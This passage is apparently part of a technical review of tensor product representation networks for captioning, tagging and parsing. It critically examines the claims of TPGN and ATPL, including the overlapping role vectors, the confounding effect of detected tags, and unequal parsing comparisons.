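Some roles also depended on context. The questions often mention the television character Doctor Who, sometimes as a name and sometimes as a common noun ("the first Doctor Who"). Across 185 cases, a standard tagging program confused the two 46 times, while using role 7 to tell them apart produced only 7 errors. The comparison favors the network a little, because Palangi and colleagues seem to have interpreted role 7 using the same questions.

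Palangi and colleagues used pronouns to test whether the network distinguished subjects from objects. Role 6 was strongly active for 111 of 124 uses of "he" and all 77 uses of "they", but for only 1 of 27 uses of "him" and none of 34 uses of "them". This difference is nearly worthless as evidence of grammatical roles, because English pronouns change form between subject and object. TPRN receives the word as input, so it could learn that "he" and "him" are different words without learning anything about subjects. A noun like "dog", which has the same form as subject and object, would have been a fair test. The researchers also used different thresholds for the two pairs, 0.52 for he/him and 0.18 for they/them.

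Requiring the network to use roles lowered its accuracy only slightly. TPRN gave exactly the right answer to 66.6% of test questions, against 67.1% for the network it modified. However, the TPRN with this score had 600 symbols and 100 roles, and the grammatical findings come from a TPRN of a different size.

### Roles in networks without built-in roles

More recent work raises the possibility that a special architecture isn't necessary. In *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (2026), McCoy, Soulos and colleagues, again including Smolensky, tested whether ordinary networks develop TPRs on their own. Their method, DISCOVER, dates from a 2019 study of recurrent networks.

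In one experiment they trained ten copies of a recurrent network to reverse lists of letters. The first half of the network compresses a list into a single vector and the second half writes the reversed list from that vector. All ten copies got every unseen list right. McCoy and colleagues then built an explicit TPR model and trained it to imitate the compressed vectors. Its code for a list is

W(Σ f ⊗ r) + b

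where f ⊗ r is the grid for one letter and its role, and W and b stretch, rotate and shift the sum. This last step matters because a network may store a perfectly regular TPR in a form that looks like noise to a person reading the numbers. Finally, they gave the imitation to the second half of the original network in place of the real vector, to see whether it still wrote the right list.

Such replacements changed behaviour little or not at all in three kinds of simple networks and seven large language models, including GPT-2-XL and Llama-3.1-8b. None of these networks has an unbinding step or a place reserved for roles.

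McCoy and colleagues also edited a language model's internal code for "the clever doctor helped the lawyer", changing the role of "clever" from the subject's adjective to the object's. The language model then behaved as if it had read "the doctor helped the clever lawyer". In another test, they fitted their TPR model to sentences in which "scientist" was never the subject, and the TPR model still worked for sentences in which "scientist" was the subject. That is hard to explain if the network uses a separate code for every combination of word and place. Zhang and McCoy note that such a scheme would need far too many codes for natural language.

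These results support the general idea behind TPGN but make its architecture look less important. If ordinary recurrent networks can develop roles without being designed to, the CNN-LSTM baseline might have developed them too. This inference is only suggestive, because reversing lists is very different from captioning photographs, and the imitation method tests roles that researchers propose in advance.

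The same method would suit TPGN's matrix. One could approximate the matrix with TPRs whose roles are based on position, part of speech, or grammatical role (subject or object), then replace the matrix with each approximation to see which one preserved the captions. One could then move a noun from subject to object in the best approximation and read the resulting caption. This would test the claim that the published paper left to ATPL.

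## What did Attentive Tensor Product Learning change, and what did it achieve?

Qiuyuan Huang, Li Deng, Dapeng Wu and Xiaodong He worked on both TPGN and ATPL. Chang Liu joined them for ATPL, but Smolensky, who had worked on TPGN, did not, though the paper cites his work. When the ATPL paper appeared in the proceedings of AAAI, a large AI conference, in July 2019, Huang was the only one of the five at Microsoft.

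Huang and colleagues kept TPGN's unbinding step but replaced the subnetworks that produce the matrix and the vector. ATPL also keeps an explicit record of the words it has generated, and it takes the picture as input for every word, whereas TPGN receives the picture only once.

### A running record of the caption

The record, S̃, is a 32×32 matrix. Each time ATPL writes a word, it adds the matrix for that word and its role, so the record is a TPR of the caption so far. An ordinary LSTM with a state of 512 numbers runs alongside. In the published paper, Huang and colleagues say they will explain this LSTM later, but they give only its size.

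To write a word, ATPL goes through these steps:

1. It joins the 1,024 numbers in the record to the 512 numbers in the LSTM's state.
2. An attention module turns this list into 2,048 weights between 0 and 1, one for each number in the image vector, and multiplies each image number by its weight.
3. A layer of learned weights turns the result into a new 32×32 matrix, Sₜ.
4. A second attention module turns the list from step 1 into 32 weights, aₜ. Multiplying these by a fixed matrix U gives the unbinding vector, uₜ = U aₜ.
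5. Multiplying the matrix by the unbinding vector gives the filler, fₜ = Sₜ uₜ, which should match the vector of the next word.
6. ATPL sets the word's role vector rₜ equal to uₜ and adds the new grid to the record.

ATPL's attention weights the numbers in a single vector for the whole picture, much as the gates in an LSTM do. In captioning, "attention" usually means weighting different regions of a picture.

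The design is simpler than TPGN's in one respect. Fillers and roles both have 32 numbers, so one multiplication returns one filler without needing 25 copies of a small matrix. The record might also help ATPL avoid TPGN's repetition, since ATPL can reduce the weight of image features it has already described. Huang and colleagues don't report how often ATPL repeats words.

Only the record is a TPR by construction. ATPL uses it only to set the attention weights and never unbinds anything from it. The words come from Sₜ, which can be any matrix that step 3 learns to produce. ATPL is therefore TPR-capable in the same sense as TPGN.

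### Why the roles always overlap

Huang and colleagues justify the decoding step by treating Sₜ as a TPR of the words still to come. They set rₜ equal to uₜ in step 6 because they assume the role vectors are at right angles to one another and have length 1.

ATPL cannot produce such vectors. The fixed matrix U is a normalised Hadamard matrix, a square grid of 1s and −1s whose columns are at right angles, scaled so that each column has length 1. Multiplying two vectors by such a matrix leaves their dot product unchanged, so for any two words i and j

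rᵢ · rⱼ = (U aᵢ) · (U aⱼ) = aᵢ · aⱼ

The weights in aᵢ and aⱼ come from a sigmoid, a function whose outputs are always greater than 0 and less than 1. Every product in the sum is therefore positive, and so is the sum. The two role vectors would be at right angles only if the sum were 0, so they can't be.

With two weights instead of 32, if a₁ is (0.9, 0.1) and a₂ is (0.1, 0.9), the Hadamard matrix turns them into roughly (0.71, 0.57) and (0.71, −0.57). The second vector now contains a negative number, but the dot product of the two is still 0.18. Unbinding the first word from a TPR built with these roles gives 0.82 times the first word's vector plus 0.18 times the second's.

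The overlap could be much smaller or much larger than this. If training pushed a different weight close to 1 for each word and the other 31 close to 0, the roles would be nearly at right angles. If all the weights stayed near 0.5, the roles would be almost identical, and unbinding would return a nearly even blend. Huang and colleagues don't report the dot products between trained role vectors, which would show how closely the roles fit ATPL's assumption.

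This flaw needn't harm the captions, because training can adjust Sₜ until the network produces the right word. The role vectors may also be linearly independent even though they overlap, and then the record loses no information. But exact unbinding would then require separate unbinding vectors, which ATPL doesn't have, so the network can only approximate the decoding equation.

### How much of the captioning gain came from tags?

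The first ATPL preprint, from February 2018, reported a CIDEr score of 0.954 and did not mention detected tags. The published paper reports 1.013 and states that ATPL "uses tags", citing the earlier captioning work by Gan and colleagues, but doesn't explain where the tags enter the network.

Detected tags are words that probably apply to a picture. In *Semantic Compositional Networks for Visual Captioning*, Gan and colleagues took the 1,000 most common nouns, verbs and adjectives in the training captions and trained a separate network to estimate the probability of each from the image. A picture of a dog on a lawn might get a probability of 1 for "dog", 0.996 for "grass" and 0.651 for "sitting". A captioner with these tags has much less to work out from the image vector.

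Their best design, SCN-LSTM, uses the tags to change the LSTM's own weights. In effect it learns a set of weights for each tag and blends the sets according to the tag probabilities s. Storing 1,000 full sets would take too much memory, so the network builds each weight matrix from three smaller parts:

W(s) = Wₐ · diag(W_b s) · W_c

All the tags share Wₐ and W_c, and the middle part sets how strongly each of 512 shared factors contributes. Changing the tags by hand changes the caption. When Gan and colleagues replaced the tags "road" and "street" with "ocean" for a picture of a red bus, SCN-LSTM generated the caption "a red bus is driving in the ocean".

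The tags make a large difference to the scores:

| Captioner | Input | CIDEr |
|---|---|---|
| CNN-LSTM | Image | 0.889 |
| LSTM | Tags | 0.952 |
| ATPL, first preprint | Image | 0.954 |
| LSTM | Image and tags, first step only | 0.970 |
| LSTM | Image at first step, tags at every step | 0.977 |
| SCN-LSTM | Image and tags | 1.012 |
| ATPL, published version | Image and tags | 1.013 |
| Five SCN-LSTMs combined | Image and tags | 1.041 |

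By the published scores, ATPL is about as good as SCN-LSTM, the only baseline in Huang and colleagues' comparison that also uses tags. ATPL scores 0.001 higher on CIDEr and METEOR, and 0.004 to 0.006 higher on the BLEU measures. In Rennie and colleagues' experiments, retraining a captioner from different random weights changed CIDEr by more than 0.001. Huang and colleagues nevertheless write that ATPL "significantly outperforms all other baseline approaches" on every measure.

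An LSTM with the same tags is arguably the fairer comparison, because Huang and colleagues present ATPL as a replacement for the LSTM at the core of a captioner. ATPL leads that LSTM by 0.036. However, "uses tags" might mean that ATPL adopted SCN-LSTM's way of blending weights, in which case the lead could come from the blending.

The preprint's gain of 0.065 over the CNN-LSTM is more impressive, at over three times the gain reported for TPGN. It still doesn't isolate the effect of roles, because ATPL receives the image at every step and the baseline receives it only once. ATPL is also large, with about 5.3 million weights in its attention modules and the layer that produces Sₜ (calculated from the published dimensions), compared with about 3 million in all of TPGN. Rennie and colleagues' simplest LSTM had already reached 0.940 with beam search.

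Huang and colleagues also inspected ATPL's captions by hand and found no grammatical mistakes, which they attribute to the role vectors. They don't report how many captions they read, who judged them, or how an LSTM's captions compared. Most COCO captions are short and simple, so a network without roles may do as well. SCN-LSTM, for instance, described a baby with a toothbrush "in its mouth", and changed this to "in her mouth" when Gan and colleagues replaced the tag "baby" with "girl".

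### Tagging newspaper text

For their other two tasks, Huang and colleagues used the Penn Treebank, a collection of texts with parts of speech and parse trees marked for every sentence. They trained on *Wall Street Journal* articles in sections 0 to 21 and 24, and tested on sections 22 and 23.

Training the tagger takes two stages. First, an LSTM compresses each sentence into a vector, and an ATPL decoder learns to reproduce the sentence from that vector. This stage needs no grammatical labels and produces an unbinding vector for every word. Second, a bidirectional LSTM reads the sequence of unbinding vectors and learns from labelled sentences to predict the tags.

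It tagged 97.3% of words correctly in section 22 and 97.4% in section 23. The Stanford tagger, a widely used program, scored 97.2% and 97.3%. The difference is about one word in a thousand, but it could be close to zero because the scores are rounded. Huang and colleagues call the Stanford tagger state of the art, but its method dates from 2003.

They conclude that the unbinding vectors capture grammatical information. That may be true, but the tagger has another source of information, the word itself. Its output is

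zₜ = softmax(W(xₜ) h→ₜ + W′(xₜ) h←ₜ)

where xₜ is the word and h→ₜ and h←ₜ are the states of the forward and backward readings. W(xₜ) has the same three-part form as the weights in SCN-LSTM, with the word in place of the image tags. In effect, every word gets its own classifier. The classifier for "the" can learn to answer "determiner" almost regardless of what the unbinding vectors contain.

The paper lacks the obvious control, which would be to train the same tagger with ordinary word vectors or random numbers in place of the unbinding vectors. The earlier tagging of captions with TPGN's vectors came closer to such a test, because those classifiers didn't see the words. But Huang, Smolensky and colleagues (2017), in *A Neural-Symbolic Approach to Natural Language Tasks*, took their labels from the Stanford parser, so their best score, 97.7%, measures agreement with another program. Captions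 are also easier to tag than newspaper prose. The researchers also tried to identify phrases, with an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 80.9%.

The ATPL paper also gives two inconsistent accounts of where its unbinding vectors come from. In one place, Huang and colleagues write that they took the vectors trained for captioning and applied them to tagging and parsing. In another, they describe training the sentence-copying network on the newspaper text. The first account would mean that a network trained on captions like "a man on a horse" had learned grammar that carried over to financial news, which would be remarkable. The second account is much more detailed and probably correct. If so, the result shows only that vectors learned from newspaper sentences are useful for tagging newspaper sentences.

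### Parsing in layers

Constituency parsing divides a sentence into nested phrases and names each one. In "John hit the ball", "the ball" is a noun phrase, and "hit the ball" is a verb phrase that contains it.

ATPL builds the tree from the bottom up. The first layer consists of the words' parts of speech. Each higher layer assigns a 0 or a 1 to every word, and neighbouring words with the same digit belong to the same group:

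| Layer | John | hit | the | ball | Groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | John / hit / the ball |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | John / hit the ball |

The next layer joins the two remaining groups into a sentence. Only a change from one digit to the other marks a boundary, as the digits have no meaning of their own.

To predict the digits, the parser runs a bidirectional LSTM over the unbinding vectors and uses each word's predicted part of speech to choose the weights. From layer 3 upwards, it averages the results over each group from the layer below, so that all words in a group get the same digit. Groups can therefore merge but never split, which makes early mistakes permanent. If layer 2 wrongly joined "hit" and "the", no higher layer could separate them. Once the layers are complete, another classifier names each group.

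Huang and colleagues compare the result with a parser by a Google team that included Oriol Vinyals, who also led the work on the CNN-LSTM captioner. Vinyals, Kaiser and colleagues (2014), in *Grammar as a Foreign Language*, treated parsing as translation. One LSTM reads the sentence and another writes the tree as a string of brackets and labels. The F1 scores were:

| Parser | Section 22 | Section 23 |
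|---|---|---|
| Vinyals and colleagues | 92.8 | 92.1 |
| ATPL | 90.0 | 90.8 |
| ATPL, given the correct groups | 96.3 | 96.5 |

In their introduction, Huang and colleagues highlight a lead of 3.5 to 4.4 points over the state of the art. They state that ATPL is given the correct tree shape and only has to label the phrases. Vinyals and colleagues' parser had to find the shape itself, so the two scores measure different tasks. When ATPL also has to find the shape, it scores below Vinyals and colleagues' parser, by 2.8 points on section 22 and 1.3 on section 23.

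Even with the correct groups, ATPL's precision is 95.2% while its recall is 97.3% and 97.8%. Precision and recall would be equal if ATPL produced as many phrases as the correct trees contain, so the gap implies that it produces 2% to 3% too many. A likely cause is inconsistent naming. A phrase can span several layers, and the program that assembles the tree starts a new phrase whenever the name changes between layers, so a single inconsistent name can add a phrase that doesn't exist.

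In another respect, the comparison is unfair to ATPL. The first version of Vinyals and colleagues' parser trained on about 7 million sentences parsed by other programs and about 90,000 from existing treebanks. Without the machine-parsed sentences, a single network scored only about 78 on section 22. A later version did much better on little data, but Kitaev and Klein (2018), in *Constituency Parsing with a Self-Attentive Encoder*, list its score on section 23 as 88.3 when trained on the *Wall Street Journal* alone. ATPL's 90.8 is 2.5 points higher. ATPL used word vectors derived from outside text, but this is still a better result than the one the paper emphasizes.

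It was far from the best parser of its time, though. In May 2018, months before the AAAI conference, Kitaev and Klein published scores on section 23 of 93.55 without outside data and 95.13 with word representations from a network trained on a large body of text. A combination of parsers by Daniel Fried and colleagues had already scored 94.66 in 2017.

Kitaev and Klein also ran the kind of controlled test that ATPL lacks, on a related idea. Their parser at first mixed information about a word's content with information about its position. Keeping the two separate throughout the network raised F1 on section 22 from 92.67 to 93.15. To check that the improvement didn't come merely from having fewer weights, they trained a version with the same weight restrictions but with the information still mixed at the input, and it scored 92.63. The experiment shows how to measure what a structural choice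 contributes, although separating content from position is not the same as binding fillers to roles.

In an early version of the ATPL paper, Huang and colleagues suggested that the unbinding vectors could capture an author's grammatical style while the fillers captured the choice of words, and that a program could use this separation to imitate any writer. They reported no experiment on this, and the published paper omits the idea.

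### Later networks with built-in roles

Other researchers used roles in tasks where the structure of the input matters more than it does in a short caption. In *Learning to Reason with Third-Order Tensor Products* (2018), Imanol Schlag and Jürgen Schmidhuber combined a recurrent network with TPRs to answer questions about very short stories. Their network performed better than earlier ones when the test stories differed systematically from the training stories.

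Sur (2019), in *TPsgtR*, returned to captioning with roles fixed in advance. A separate program finds subject-relation-object triplets in the picture, and the captioner binds each part to its own column of a 4×4 Hadamard matrix. Because the network uses these columns directly instead of mixing them with positive weights, they are at right angles, unlike ATPL's role vectors. The better of Sur's two captioners scored 34.9 on BLEU-4, against 36.2 for a leading captioner without roles. Sur attributed the shortfall partly to the program that finds the triplets, which was about 28% accurate. Since Sur assigned the subject and object roles by hand, the experiment did not test whether a network would discover them.

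Smolensky described two more ambitious networks in Microsoft Research's *Next-generation architectures bridge gap between neural and symbolic representations with neural symbols* (2019). One of them, TP-N2F, translates English descriptions into short programs. It raised the best success rate from 59% to 72% on a set of mathematical word problems and from 77% to 93% on a set of programming problems.

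TP-Transformer adds TPRs to the Transformer, the architecture behind most modern language models. It raised the best score on a large collection of school mathematics problems from 76% to 84%. Smolensky showed results for one version trained as much as the previous best model and another trained about 2.5 times as much. He did not say which one scored 84%, so extra training may account for part of the gain.

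The trained TP-Transformer also encoded digits differently depending on whether they were numerators or denominators. In "2/5 + 3/7", it encoded the 5 partly through its relation to the division sign above it, and it used different relations for numerators. This is closer to a structural role than anything in the ATPL results, because a digit can be a numerator or a denominator just as a noun can be a subject or an object. Smolensky presented this as a first observation, and the post doesn't test how changing the relation affects the answer.
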